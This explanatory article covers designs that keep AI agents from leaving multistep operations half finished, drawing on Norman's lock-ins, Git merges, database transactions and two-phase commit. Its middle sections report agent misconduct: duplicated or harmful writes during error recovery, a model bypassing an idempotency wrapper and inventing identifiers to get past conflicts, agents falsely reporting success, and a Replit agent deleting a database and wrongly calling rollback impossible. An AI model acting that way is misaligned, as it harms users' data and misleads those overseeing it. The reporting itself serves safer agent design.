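# Lock-ins that keep AI agents from leaving multistep operations half finished

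## What is a lock-in, and which operations need one?

A lock-in is a design that keeps an operation active until it reaches a state where it is safe to stop. The idea comes from the design of everyday objects and desktop software, and it now has a new use in AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal set by a person, choosing one step after another. Many of these steps, such as paying an invoice, booking a seat or rewriting a database table, change something in the world. Some of these changes are harmless on their own, but others make sense only as a set, and an agent that stops partway through the set can leave its user worse off than if it had never started.

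### Norman's lock-in

Don Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, writes that a lock-in "keeps an operation active, preventing someone from prematurely stopping it". He treats it as one of three forcing functions, which are constraints that make failure at one stage block the next. The other two are interlocks and lockouts. An interlock forces steps to happen in the right order (a microwave oven cuts its power when the door opens). A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents an event (a gate at the ground floor stops people fleeing a fire from running on into the basement).

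Jail cells and playpens are his literal examples. His software example is the prompt that appears when someone tries to close a program with unsaved work. The prompt does not force anyone to save. It forces a choice between saving the work and deliberately throwing it away, so that nobody loses it by accident. Norman finds the prompt so dependable that he closes programs without saving first, knowing that it will appear. (He also mentions the commercial sense of the word, in which a company makes its products incompatible with those of its competitors so that customers stay. That is a different matter.)

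Norman (2002), in an earlier edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, gave an example that comes closer to what agents need. People were turning off their word processors without saving. He imagined a "soft" on-off switch that would signal the program to quit, check that all files were safe, wait for the remaining housekeeping to finish, and only then cut the power. He added that there should also be a normal switch to serve as an override in special situations and in cases where a software fault disables the soft one.

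Norman later met this problem at Apple. The Macintosh already had a Shut Down command that let each application clean up before the system cut the power. But one model had its power button directly under the floppy disk slot, and customers who mistook it for an eject button turned off the machine and sometimes lost their work. *Design as Practiced* describes the committee that tried to fix this. Its final proposal was a soft power key on the keyboard, which forced an emergency shutdown if the user held it down for more than five seconds. The committee needed the forced shutdown because a crashed operating system cannot perform a graceful one. Norman was unhappy with the result but could think of nothing better.

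A second weakness of forcing functions is that people disable them. For a short period, new cars in the United States would not start until everyone in them had fastened a seat belt. The mechanism could not tell a passenger from a package on the seat, and it often broke. Norman reports that most drivers had their mechanics disconnect it, and that legislators soon changed the law. He concludes that a forcing function has to be reliable and distinguish legitimate exceptions from illegitimate ones. The seat belt device was an interlock, but the lesson also applies to lock-ins. If an agent's software keeps a run going after the task has become impossible, or after the user has changed her mind, she will probably kill the process, which is one of the surest ways to leave an operation half finished.

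### A transfer with an unsafe middle

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a function such as "read this file" or "send this payment". The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call, returns the result to the model and decides when the run ends. An external effect is any change a tool call makes outside the agent's own memory, such as to a bank balance, an inbox or a database row.

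Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer 100 from account A to account B. Account A holds 300 and account B holds 50, so the user owns 350. The agent has one tool that withdraws money and another that deposits it. After the withdrawal, A holds 200 and B still holds 50, so the total is 100 too low. A partial state like this one is the state of the world after some, but not all, steps of an operation have taken effect. Depositing first also creates a partial state, because A holds 300 and B holds 150 until the withdrawal, so the total is 100 too high.

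Reordering the steps does help with some operations. Many cash machines return the card before they release the money, because customers used to take the money and forget the card. Norman notes that people can still leave too early, but that they seldom forget the money, since it is what they came for. No order fixes the transfer, because whichever account the agent changes first, the books are wrong until it changes the other.

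There are two ways to close the operation properly. Committing it makes all its effects final, which leaves 200 in A and 150 in B. Aborting it cancels it and removes any effects it has already had, which returns A to 300 and leaves B at 50. Occasionally neither is possible at the time. For example, the bank may have frozen B after the withdrawal while the tool for returning money to A is out of service. The agent can then hand the operation to a named party, such as a bank clerk or the user, with a record that the withdrawal took effect and the deposit did not.

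An agent may leave an operation only at one of its permitted ends, which are full completion, full reversal and a documented handover. The handover is the weakest of the three because the 100 is still missing, but it ensures that somebody knows about the gap and is responsible for closing it.

Many operations don't need a lock-in. An agent that reads forty files to answer a question can stop after the seventeenth, and the files will be unchanged. The only loss is the time it takes to read them again. *Knowing What To Do* (Guarnera, 2025), a set of course slides on Norman's book, uses an online checkout page as an example of an interlock, because the shopper has to enter shipping and billing details before placing the order. The shopper can still leave before then, and no lock-in is needed to prevent this because no money or goods have moved.

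An operation with external effects needs a lock-in only if some rule ties its steps together, so that one effect is wrong without the others. In the transfer, the rule is that the total stays at 350, and in a trip booking it is that the hotel nights match the flights. If an agent is sending reminders to fifty customers and stops after twenty, the twenty reminders are still fine on their own. But if the messages announce a new time for a meeting, twenty people will turn up at the new time and thirty at the old one.

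Work that stays inside one machine is better made safe to stop at any moment, so that it needs no lock-in. *How To Shutdown a Computer* (2009), a blog post, argues that all personal computers should work this way. Flipping the switch should turn the machine off at once, no application should be able to block it, and the system should restore every window and document when the power returns. Editors that save continuously have already made the old save prompt largely unnecessary. But this design does not cover effects outside the machine. Restoring the computer gives the agent its memory back, but the 100 is still missing from the two accounts.

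### How Git keeps an unfinished merge open

Programmers work with a software lock-in nearly every day. Git, the program most of them use to track versions of their code, has a merge command that combines two lines of development. If both sides have changed the same passage, Git stops for a person to decide between them. The project is then partly merged. Git has already updated the files that combined cleanly and has written conflict markers into the others, with both versions one after the other.

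Git also records that a merge is in progress. It sets two references: MERGE_HEAD points to the version being merged in, and ORIG_HEAD points to where the current branch stood before the merge. The merge then stays open until somebody completes or aborts it. After resolving the conflicts, the programmer runs `git merge --continue`, which checks that an interrupted merge is in progress and then records the result. Running `git merge --abort` instead tries to restore the state from before the merge.

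Rebase, a related command that reapplies a series of changes on top of a different starting point, works in much the same way. When a change causes trouble, the user can continue the rebase, skip that change, or abort and return to where the rebase began. An older Git script for rebase uses two directories, rebase-merge and rebase-apply, inside the folder where Git stores its own data, and checks whether a rebase is already in progress when the user runs it. Because such records are on disk, they remain after the terminal window closes, and a different person or agent who opens the project a week later can find the operation still unfinished.

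The design has two gaps that matter for agents. The first is that "abort" cannot always restore the project to its starting state. If the programmer had unsaved changes when the merge began, Git may be unable to reconstruct them, and its developers discourage merging in that condition. Undoing an operation requires a record of the starting point, so that record should be saved before the first step. Git provides some protection itself by stopping before it changes anything if local changes overlap with files that the merge may need to update.

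The second gap is the "quit" option, which makes Git discard its record of the merge and leave the files as they are. A person may have good reasons to use it, but in the terms used for the transfer, it is an exit into a partial state. An agent that picks it because the command runs without an error has abandoned the operation while appearing to complete it.

### What cuts an operation short

An operation can stop midway for several reasons, and they differ in how much is left to clean up with.

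The mildest failure is an error in a step. For example, the bank rejects the deposit because account B no longer exists, and the tool returns an error message to the agent, which is still running. A timeout is worse. The harness sends the deposit request, gets no reply within thirty seconds and gives up, and neither the harness nor the model can determine whether the money arrived. In a crash, the harness or the computer it runs on stops, so any cleanup the agent was going to do does not happen.

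The fourth reason applies only to agents. An ordinary program follows steps a programmer set in advance, so it doesn't switch to another task between the withdrawal and the deposit. An agent chooses each step as it goes. After the withdrawal, it may decide that another approach is better, turn to a problem it noticed along the way, or wrongly conclude that it has finished. Nothing has technically failed, and no error message appears.

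Finally, a person can stop the agent by pressing a button, sending a new instruction, or setting a limit on steps or spending in advance. This is the hardest of the five to design for, because a lock-in has to let the person still do so.

The longer the operation, the more chances any of these has to strike. A purely illustrative calculation gives the scale. Take an operation of n steps, and let p be the chance that an interruption arrives just before any given step takes effect. Assume that the chances are independent and that nobody resumes or reverses an interrupted operation. It ends in a partial state whenever the first step takes effect and the full set does not:

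P(partial state) = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten steps and a 1% chance of interruption at each, this is 0.99 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 8.6%. For the two-step transfer it is about 1%, and for fifty steps it is 38.5%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the ten-step figure to 0.9%, but the figure does not reach zero for any operation of two or more steps unless p does. Real interruptions are not independent. An expired password blocks every later step that depends on it, and a person is most likely to press stop when something already looks wrong.

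The formula also shows that only failures between the first external effect and the last one can leave the operation half finished. If the agent withdraws the 100, makes eight harmless lookups and then deposits it, nine more steps have to succeed after the withdrawal, so the risk is the ten-step figure of 8.6%. If the agent makes the same eight lookups first and the two payments last, the risk falls to about 0.9%, with the same ten steps and no added mechanism. This reordering is worth doing in any case, but it doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the agent can still fail between the two payments.

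### Where the physical comparison breaks down

Unlike the bars of a playpen, a software lock-in works only while a program is running, and any program can stop because the power fails, memory runs out, or an operator ends the process. Apple's committee ran into the same limit when it kept a forced shutdown for cases where the operating system had crashed. So a harness that only refuses to let the model end its run protects against a change of course but not against a crash.

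If a process dies partway through an operation, software can keep the partial state from causing problems for others. It can hide the partial state so that nobody outside sees the withdrawal until the deposit is ready too, as a database does for a transfer between two of its own accounts. It can undo the partial state by putting the 100 back into A. Or it can make sure something else finishes the operation, such as a second process that looks for open operations and makes the missing deposit.

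Each of these depends on information that is still available after the agent stops. Whoever undoes the withdrawal has to know that it happened, and whoever completes the transfer has to know that the deposit was never made. If that information is only in the model's working context, the crash that caused the problem can also erase it.

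## What happens after an agent's operation fails partway?

When a step fails with an error, the agent is still running and can try again, but the retry can do damage of its own, especially when the agent acts by writing code. Many agents write short blocks of code that make several tool calls in a row. Suppose account A holds 300 and account B holds 50. A block withdraws 100 from A and then tries to deposit it in B, but the agent has misspelled the name of the deposit function. The withdrawal takes effect and the block stops with an error. The agent corrects the spelling and runs the whole block again, which withdraws another 100 from A before depositing 100 in B. A now holds 100 and B holds 150, so the user is 100 short, but the second run produced no error and the agent reports success.

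*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured how often a recovery of this kind does harm. It studied failures that arose naturally in code the agents had written, whereas earlier tests had mostly used injected faults, such as simulated timeouts.

### Replaying failures from recorded runs

The material came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to do everyday tasks in simulated shopping, mail, file and payment applications. The applications keep their data in databases, and researchers can replay a run exactly, so they can inspect the data at any point in the run.

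In 13,988 recorded runs, Trofimov and Novikov found 1,897 failed code blocks with at least one write (a call that changes data) before the line that failed. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote its code and issued the same writes again. This figure alone doesn't show harm, because repeating a write matters for some calls, such as placing an order, but not for others, such as setting a delivery address to the same value.

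To find out which recoveries did damage, they sampled 200 episodes from a slightly enlarged list of 1,917. Because older models dominated the list, they took 100 episodes at random from models released before 2025 and 100 from models released in 2025 and 2026. They then reran each episode's recorded code and saved the databases before the failed block, just after it, and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two snapshots showed whether the block had left a partial state, and comparing the last two showed what the agent had changed while recovering.

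Two language models independently judged whether any of the later changes went against the task. A change was harmful if the task statement did not allow it, so buying the wrong product counted, but swapping products in the cart did not. The models agreed on whether there had been a harmful action in 169 of the 200 episodes. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.63, which is only moderate agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect). The researchers used the database to settle the disagreements, and one of them reviewed every recovery labelled harmful. He also labelled 60 of the undisputed episodes without seeing the models' answers, and matched them on 59.

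### How often recovery did harm

The snapshots confirmed a partial state in 145 of the 200 episodes. The researchers could determine the outcome in 143 of these, and the agent's recovery was harmful in 30, or 21%. Older models make up 73% of the full list but only half of the sample. After correcting for this, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

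Twenty of the 30 recoveries duplicated an effect. Four destroyed something the user already had, and in three of these the agent emptied a shopping cart that was full before the run. The other six made a new wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for or saving an address with the text of a message where the street should be. The agents had repaired none of the 30 violations by the end of their runs.

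All of this harm occurred in episodes where the agent made further write calls after the failure. None of the 20 episodes (out of 143) in which it made no further write call counted as harmful, but the count covers only what an agent did after the failure, so it leaves out operations that an agent abandoned half done. A lock-in that only keeps the agent working would therefore not have prevented the harmful cases, and it could add to them by pushing more agents into a second attempt.

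The 24.6% comes from one simulated benchmark, and 136 of the 145 confirmed episodes involve the shopping application, so it should not be treated as a general rate for AI agents. The snapshots covered the file, mail and payment applications only in part, so the researchers couldn't check many of the writes there. In 20 of the 48 episodes with a clear outcome but no confirmed partial state, the recovery was harmful, and most of those 20 followed writes to these three applications. The rate outside shopping could well be higher, but the study can't establish this.

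It also provides little evidence about the strongest current models. Only 9 of the 200 episodes use models from 2026. One setup of gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, supplied 86 of the 100 newer episodes. Its recoveries were harmful in 11 of 77 confirmed cases, against 19 of 66 for the other models together, so the overall result does not depend on it. But these data don't show whether newer models generally recover better or this one setup just behaves differently.

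The study also doesn't prove that the failed block caused the harm. Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that an agent that orders the wrong product after an error might have ordered it anyway. Testing whether the failure was responsible would require comparing these runs with similar ones in which nothing failed. The duplications are easier to connect to the failure, since the agent was redoing work that had already taken effect.

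### Why a search for repeated calls misses most harm

If agents tend to repeat themselves after an error, an obvious safeguard is a monitor that watches for repeats. Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple monitor that looked at the first block after the failure. It raised an alarm if that block called a function that creates or adds something and the agent had already made a successful write with the same function, regardless of the arguments.

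The sample contained 51 harmful recoveries, including 21 that followed an unconfirmed partial state. Of the monitor's alarms, 91% pointed to real harm. The monitor caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all 51 harmful recoveries. Of the 30 it missed, 23 were deletions or wrong changes. These may have no earlier call for the monitor to compare them with, as when an agent empties a user's cart for the first time. The other seven were duplications that came later than the first new block or used a different function.

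The monitor did worst on the newer models, catching 15% of the harm, because only a quarter of the harmful recoveries there were duplications. A second test, which counted identical objects in the database instead of calls, caught 35% of all harm, even less than the monitor caught overall.

Detecting the rest means comparing the state of the data with what the task allowed. The researchers' own tools got this wrong at first. Their snapshots skipped large tables, so they missed every change to a shopping cart. Seven episodes initially passed as harmless because the agent had written to tables that the snapshots did not cover. An operator who checks the final state of a real system could also miss changes in the parts they don't check.

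### Telling a retry from a new operation

Preventing a duplicate is better than detecting it. The usual tool is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of acting again. This requires a way to decide when two requests are the same operation. Trofimov and Novikov examined two options, letting the model decide and basing the decision on the content of the call.

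For the first, they ran a small pilot with 17 of the recorded episodes. They replayed each one up to and including the failed block, then let gpt-oss-20b continue for at most 12 more blocks. They put a wrapper around the tools and asked the model to attach an identifier to every write. If the identifier was new, the wrapper carried out the call. If the model reused an identifier, the wrapper returned the stored result, or reported a conflict if the arguments had changed.

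Without the wrapper, 6 of the 17 continuations were harmful. With the wrapper enforcing the identifiers, 5 were, but the model bypassed the wrapper by sending 503 of its 823 write requests directly to the applications. When the researchers blocked that route too, the direct writes stopped, but 7 continuations were harmful. Differences this small are within the noise of a pilot, so the only safe conclusion is that the identifiers made no detectable difference.

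In the individual runs, the model gave the repeated operation a new identifier when it rewrote its code, so the wrapper treated it as new work. In another version of the test, the researchers assigned identifiers to the failed block's calls. The wrapper then reported three conflicts when the model tried to repeat finished work, and each time the model got past the conflict by inventing another identifier. The wrapper gives little protection if the agent can create its own identifiers. The pilot used one small model and one prompt, and better instructions might help, but Trofimov and Novikov note that tests with injected faults found stronger models doing the same thing.

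The second candidate would have the harness, rather than the model, build the key from the function name and its arguments, so that identical calls always get identical keys. Trofimov and Novikov tested this only in retrospect, by checking whether each harmful write in the 30 harmful recoveries would have matched an earlier successful one. The strict version of the key required all arguments except login details to match. The loosest compared only the fields that identify the object, the quantity and the amount.

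| Harm | Example | Harmful recoveries | All harmful writes matched, strict key | All harmful writes matched, loosest key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | The same address saved again under new names | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Destruction | A cart emptied that was full before the run | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong change | An order for a product outside the task | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 30 | 14 | 18 |

So a key of this kind would have covered most duplications but none of the wrong orders. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that an agent doesn't change the arguments and try again when its call is refused.

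The key would also have blocked work the task needed. Suppose an agent puts a lamp in the cart, clears the cart after the shop rejects the order, and then adds the lamp again for a second attempt. Both additions have the same content, but they are different operations. A harness that treated the second as a repeat would return the old success message and leave the cart empty. In the confirmed episodes, between 250 and 254 required writes would have matched earlier ones in this way, depending on the version of the key. They were spread over 30 episodes, and the agent had done no harm in 23 of them. The key would have interfered with legitimate work in as many episodes as there were harmful recoveries.

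A better design needs a reliable way to tell where an operation begins and ends, and neither the model's labels nor the content of the calls provides one. Trofimov and Novikov suggest narrowing what an agent may write during a recovery, and point to the older idea of holding back a block's writes until the whole block succeeds, but they evaluated neither. They also warn against treating a list of what the failed block did as permission to delete all of it. An abort should remove what the operation added and keep what was there before, a distinction the agents that emptied the carts failed to make.

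### The Gemini CLI file loss

In AppWorld the agent received an error message, but in July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files after an agent overlooked a failure entirely. He was trying out coding agents and was using Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. Gupta published an account on GitHub, and the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, links to what is presented as the full transcript. The original post has since disappeared.

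The engineer Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, retells the episode, and a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage quotes some of the commands. Together they give this sequence:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the existing files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent found that it could not rename the folder it was running in. It then issued a command to create the new folder next to the old one. The command failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked.
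3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to move the files into the folder that did not exist.
4. It listed the contents of the old folder, saw no files there and declared this stage complete.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse the operation. The agent searched for the files, failed to find them and told him that they were lost.

What happened to the files in the third step is less certain. Gupta thought that because the folder didn't exist, Windows gave each file the folder's name in turn, so each file overwrote the one before it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeats this account, in which one file survived. But Gupta also wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with AI's help. Several commenters doubted his explanation. One pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files onto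 a single file name, and another that the overwritten file should have appeared in the later listings but did not. A third claimed that Windows would have created the missing folder automatically. They did not agree on what had happened instead.

### Where a check would have held

Whichever explanation is right, the agent moved the files without confirming that their destination existed. The simplest protection would have been an interlock in Norman's sense, with the harness blocking the move until the folder was there. Commands normally return a code showing whether they succeeded, which the harness can read without relying on the model's interpretation. Adding a backslash to the end of the destination might also have been enough. One commenter showed that Windows then treats the destination as a folder and, if the folder doesn't exist, reports that it cannot find the path and moves nothing.

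The agent checked for completion in the wrong place, the old folder, which would be empty whether the files had moved safely or vanished. The operation was permitted to end only when every file was in the new folder, and a lock-in should have kept it open until a comparison with a list made beforehand confirmed this. A rule telling the agent to continue until it was done would not have helped, because the agent's own check had already passed.

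The agent may also have sent the files to a place it couldn't inspect, since it told Gupta that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside its project folder. A harness that requires a check of the result could have detected this before the first move and blocked the operation.

A different order of steps could also have protected the files. Moving a file removes the original at once. If the agent had copied everything first, compared the copies with the originals and deleted the originals last, the missing folder would have delayed Gupta without losing any of his data.

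Once the files were gone, asking the same agent to restore them was risky. Vanlightly argues that an agent with mistaken beliefs about which files are on the disk may do more damage while trying to repair it. An agent can also wrongly report that lost data can't be recovered. Earlier that month, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

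Vanlightly recommends safeguards that work independently of the agent, including a journal that logs each operation before it runs and versioned data that keeps earlier copies. Gupta would have needed both. The journal would have shown which commands had run, but reversing those commands would not have restored anything, because there were no files at the destination to move back.

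## How does a transaction guarantee all or nothing?

Databases have long had the two safeguards that Gupta lacked, a journal of each change and a copy of the earlier data. Databases combine these safeguards in the transaction, a group of changes that either takes effect as a whole or leaves nothing behind. This property is called atomicity. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none of them. The paper also lists two other properties. Consistency means that a transaction obeys the system's rules (such as the total of 350 in the transfer), and durability means that its effects survive later failures.

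A program opens a transaction with BEGIN, makes its changes, and closes it with either COMMIT or an abort, which most databases call ROLLBACK.

### Writing the log before the data

A database keeps its records in data files on disk, but it changes them in memory first and updates the files later. It also keeps a log on disk that it only adds to. Under write-ahead logging, the database must write a description of each change to this log before it writes the change to the data files. *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, a page in the manual of the PostgreSQL database, explains that the database then doesn't have to update its data files at every commit, because it can rebuild any missing change from the log.

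In Gray's design, each log record for a change names the transaction, the object and the type of operation, and gives the time, the old value and the new value. It also links to the transaction's previous and next records, so that recovery can follow them in either direction. The transfer of 100 from account A to account B produces four records:

1. Transaction T1 begins.
2. T1 changes A from 300 to 200.
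3. T1 changes B from 50 to 150.
4. T1 commits.

The transfer becomes final when the fourth record is on disk, even if the data files still show the old balances. A crash wipes the memory but leaves the log and the data files. When the database restarts, it redoes the changes of every transaction with a commit record and undoes the changes of every transaction without one.

| When the crash happens | Records in the log | What recovery does | Balances afterwards |
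|---|---|---|---|
| Before any write | None, or 1 | Nothing, since no balance has changed | A 300, B 50 |
| Between the debit and the credit | 1 and 2 | Puts A back to 300 | A 300, B 50 |
| After both, before the commit record | 1 to 3 | Puts B back to 50, then A back to 300 | A 300, B 50 |
| After the commit record | 1 to 4 | Sets A to 200 and B to 150 if the data files lack these values | A 200, B 150 |

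In the third case the books already balance, yet recovery discards the transfer. Only the commit record shows that the program had finished, because a further step, such as charging a fee, might still have been due even with a correct total.

The second case works only if record 2 reaches the log before the new balance of 200 reaches the data file. Otherwise, a crash between the two writes would leave A at 200, and the log would not contain the 300 that recovery has to restore.

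The machine may crash again during recovery, so Gray requires that undoing or redoing a change twice have the same result as doing so once. Version numbers on the data usually ensure this, because recovery skips any change the data already reflect.

PostgreSQL gets the same balances slightly differently, by writing a new version of a row next to the old one. If the transaction aborts, later queries check its status and ignore the new version. As the blog post *Postgres WAL* explains, PostgreSQL's log therefore needs only the information for redoing changes, and a cleanup process called VACUUM later removes the dead versions.

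### What happens when the client disappears

Suppose the database is running normally but the agent crashes after the withdrawal. A PostgreSQL transaction stays open until the client ends it or the connection closes, and AWS notes in its PostgreSQL guidance that closing the connection rolls the transaction back. Full reversal is a permitted outcome, and here it happens by default, without the agent having to clean up or report the failure.

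This would have prevented the double withdrawal caused by the misspelled deposit function. If both steps had been in one transaction and the failed block had closed its connection, A's balance would have been back at 300 before the second attempt. When PostgreSQL itself rejects a statement, it cancels the transaction without waiting for the client. According to *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a blog series on PostgreSQL settings, a session in this state has already released its locks and only takes up a connection.

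Rollback is less certain when the agent turns to another task and leaves the connection open, or when the connection belongs to a separate tool server that keeps running after the process that runs the model has died. For these cases, PostgreSQL has a timeout that ends any session left idle inside an open transaction. But postgresqlco.nf's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout* gives the default as zero, which means off. CYBERTEC's *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout* suggests 30 to 60 seconds, provided the limit is longer than the client's legitimate thinking time. Anyone who wants an agent's abandoned work to roll back in every case has to turn this setting on.

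The guarantee covers only what happens between BEGIN and COMMIT. If "withdraw" and "deposit" are separate tools that each commit their own transaction, the agent can still stop between them. A single "transfer" tool that makes both changes in one transaction removes this gap. (PostgreSQL can even include most changes to the structure of its tables in a transaction.)

Atomicity also doesn't guarantee that the transfer is sensible. *Agentic Transaction* (2026), which proposes database-style guarantees for agents, notes that a model can produce a plan that runs without error but uses the wrong tool or relies on an outdated observation. The database will still commit that plan. Gray writes that after the commit, only another transaction can correct the result.

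### Two-phase commit

If A and B are in different databases, each database can guarantee only its own half of the transfer. With two-phase commit, neither database commits until both have confirmed that they can.

Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman describe the protocol in *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of their 1987 textbook on databases. One process, the coordinator, runs it, and the databases are the participants:

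1. The coordinator sends both databases a request to prepare and vote.
2. A database that is able to commit saves its changes and a "yes" record in its log, and then votes yes. A database that can't commit votes no and aborts.
3. If both votes are yes, the coordinator writes a commit record in its own log and then sends the decision to both databases. If a vote is no or fails to arrive in time, it aborts the transaction and informs any database that voted yes.
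4. Each database carries out the decision and releases its locks.

The coordinator has to log a commit before sending it. Otherwise it could send the commit to A's database, crash, restart, find no decision in its log, and abort the deposit to B.

A database may abort on its own for any reason until it votes yes. After that, it must learn the decision before it can commit or abort. Gray compares this to a wedding, in which neither partner can back out alone after saying "I do", but the couple is not married until the minister pronounces it.

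This is a stricter lock-in for the databases than an ordinary transaction. Neither a long wait nor a crash releases them. If a database restarts and finds a yes record without a decision, it has to lock the affected rows again and get the decision from the coordinator. The agent is hardly bound. If it disappears before asking for a commit, the databases can still abort, and once the coordinator has logged a commit, they can finish without the agent.

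### When the coordinator fails

If both databases vote yes and the coordinator crashes before sending its decision, each database is in doubt, meaning it must follow a decision it hasn't received. If A's database commits on its own but the decision was to abort, A loses 100 that B never receives. If it aborts on its own but the decision was to commit, A keeps its 300, B rises to 150, and the user has 100 too much.

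The databases can sometimes resolve this by contacting each other. If B's database has received the decision, it can share it, and if it hasn't voted yet, both can safely abort. But if both have voted yes and neither has received a decision, they have to wait. They can't safely commit, because the coordinator may have given up on a late vote and recorded an abort. This waiting is called blocking, and the affected rows stay locked until it ends.

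According to *Distributed Recovery*, no commit protocol can avoid blocking entirely if messages can get lost or all the machines can fail at once. A three-phase protocol avoids blocking when some machines crash and the others can still communicate. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), an overview of distributed systems, says it is often better to keep two phases and make the participants more resilient.

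In PostgreSQL, the PREPARE TRANSACTION command puts a transaction in the in-doubt state. Closing the connection normally rolls back an unfinished transaction, but a prepared transaction no longer belongs to a session, so it remains. Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual page, warns against leaving a transaction prepared for long, because it keeps all its locks, interferes with the removal of old row versions, and in extreme cases can force the database to shut down.

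An administrator who can't wait for the coordinator can commit or roll back the prepared transaction by hand. Database engineers call this a heuristic decision, though it is often a guess. If it differs from the coordinator's decision, one database has committed and the other has aborted, which is the partial state the protocol was supposed to prevent. The administrator should therefore record the choice and make somebody responsible for comparing the accounts once the coordinator is back.

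### Replicating the coordinator

The coordinator's failure blocks the transaction because the decision may be in a log that nobody can read until the machine returns. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) solves this by storing the necessary information on several machines. It uses Paxos, which lets a group of machines agree on one value as long as a majority of them is working. A group of 2F + 1 machines can lose F and still make progress, so three machines tolerate one failure.

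In the Paxos Commit protocol, a group of machines agrees on each database's vote. One machine leads, and if it fails, another takes over and reads what a majority of the group has recorded. The new leader must keep any yes vote that the group may already have agreed on. If the group can't have agreed on a vote for a database, the new leader may propose an abort for that database. The databases then learn the outcome without waiting for the first leader to return.

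Appointing a replacement coordinator is not enough, because the old one may still be running and the two could send different decisions. Gray and Lamport criticise the textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman for not explaining what a database should do in that case. Under Paxos, two leaders may delay a decision but can't produce conflicting ones.

The extra protection adds relatively few messages and little delay. In a normal run with N databases, two-phase commit takes 3N − 1 messages, while Paxos Commit takes (N + 1)(F + 3) − 4, where F is the number of failures it can tolerate. For the transfer, with two databases and protection against one failure, Paxos Commit takes eight messages instead of five, and the databases learn the result after five message delays instead of four. Another option is to replicate the participants. *Consus* (2016) describes how Google's Spanner database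 uses ordinary two-phase commit but runs each participant on a group of machines.

### What locks cost when a model is thinking

Replication shortens the wait after a failure, but it doesn't help if the transaction is slow. Until T1 commits, the database has to keep T1's new balances from affecting other transactions. Otherwise another program could see 200 in A, refuse a payment of 250 and commit that refusal. T1 might then roll back and return A to 300. Databases usually prevent this with locks. A transaction that wants to change a row has to wait while another transaction holds a write lock on it.

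This works well when transactions are short. Those Gray had in mind lasted a second or two, and he reported that about one in a thousand had to wait. Deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for the other, were rarer still, but they appeared to rise with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of transaction size. By that rule, transactions twice as large produce sixteen times as many deadlocks.

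An agent can hold a lock for much longer. In this example, with invented numbers, A is a company's main account. An agent withdraws 100 from it inside a transaction, then reasons for 60 seconds before making the deposit. During that time, another payment from A arrives every two seconds, and each needs the row for only 0.05 seconds.

By the end of the minute, 30 payments are waiting, and they have waited 29 seconds on average. If the company's software shares 20 database connections, the agent holds one, and the waiting payments take up the other 19 within 38 seconds. From then on, even requests that don't involve A can't reach the database.

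If each transaction locks a row for h seconds, at most 1/h transactions can use the row per second. A 0.05-second lock allows 20 transactions per second, but a 60-second lock allows only one per minute. If agents that hold the lock for 60 seconds arrive more than once a minute, the queue keeps growing. An idle timeout of 30 seconds would clear the queue by aborting the agent's work every time, and a longer timeout would let the queue build up again.

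In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how locks affect pairs of agents. They took ten tasks from two benchmarks, one simulating office work and the other involving repairs to a live server cluster, and added a second agent to each task whose work would conflict with the first agent's. They ran each pair ten times under each method.

One method was two-phase locking, which is a different technique from two-phase commit. An agent locks everything it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes. The agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run and finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they ran one after another. In one case, an agent waited about 21 seconds and then had to redo all its work. Running the agents without coordination was about 1.5 times as fast, but only 13% of those runs ended correctly.

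Lyu and colleagues designed these pairs to conflict, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary use. Locking everything an agent reads also makes deadlocks more likely, since agents tend to read widely before they change anything. PostgreSQL doesn't normally lock rows that a query only reads, so it would probably deadlock less, but it would also allow some of the errors that the read locks prevented.

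The alternative to locking is to let both agents work and check for conflicts at the end. In the same tests, this forced an agent to start over 0.95 times per run. It was slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for). *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore recommends locks where wasting a model call is worse than losing an agent's contribution. However, an agent in its system that can't get a lock drops the operation instead of waiting. In a test with one agent editing and another reviewing, this discarded the reviewer's change in every session. Dropping an operation may be acceptable for a comment on a document, but not for a payment.

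A simpler solution for the transfer is to keep the model's reasoning out of the transaction. The agent reads the balances, thinks for as long as it needs and then calls the "transfer" tool. The tool opens a transaction, checks that A still holds enough money, makes both changes and commits within a fraction of a second. If the check fails, the agent has to think again, but a check on one balance should fail much less often than a check on everything the agent has read.

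### Services that can't prepare

This works only if both accounts are in databases that the tool can include in a transaction, and most services an agent uses don't allow that. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a command that changes a running server cluster. The cluster has to carry out the command before the agent can see the result and continue, so the change can't wait in a prepared state. Email and card payments usually have no prepare step either.

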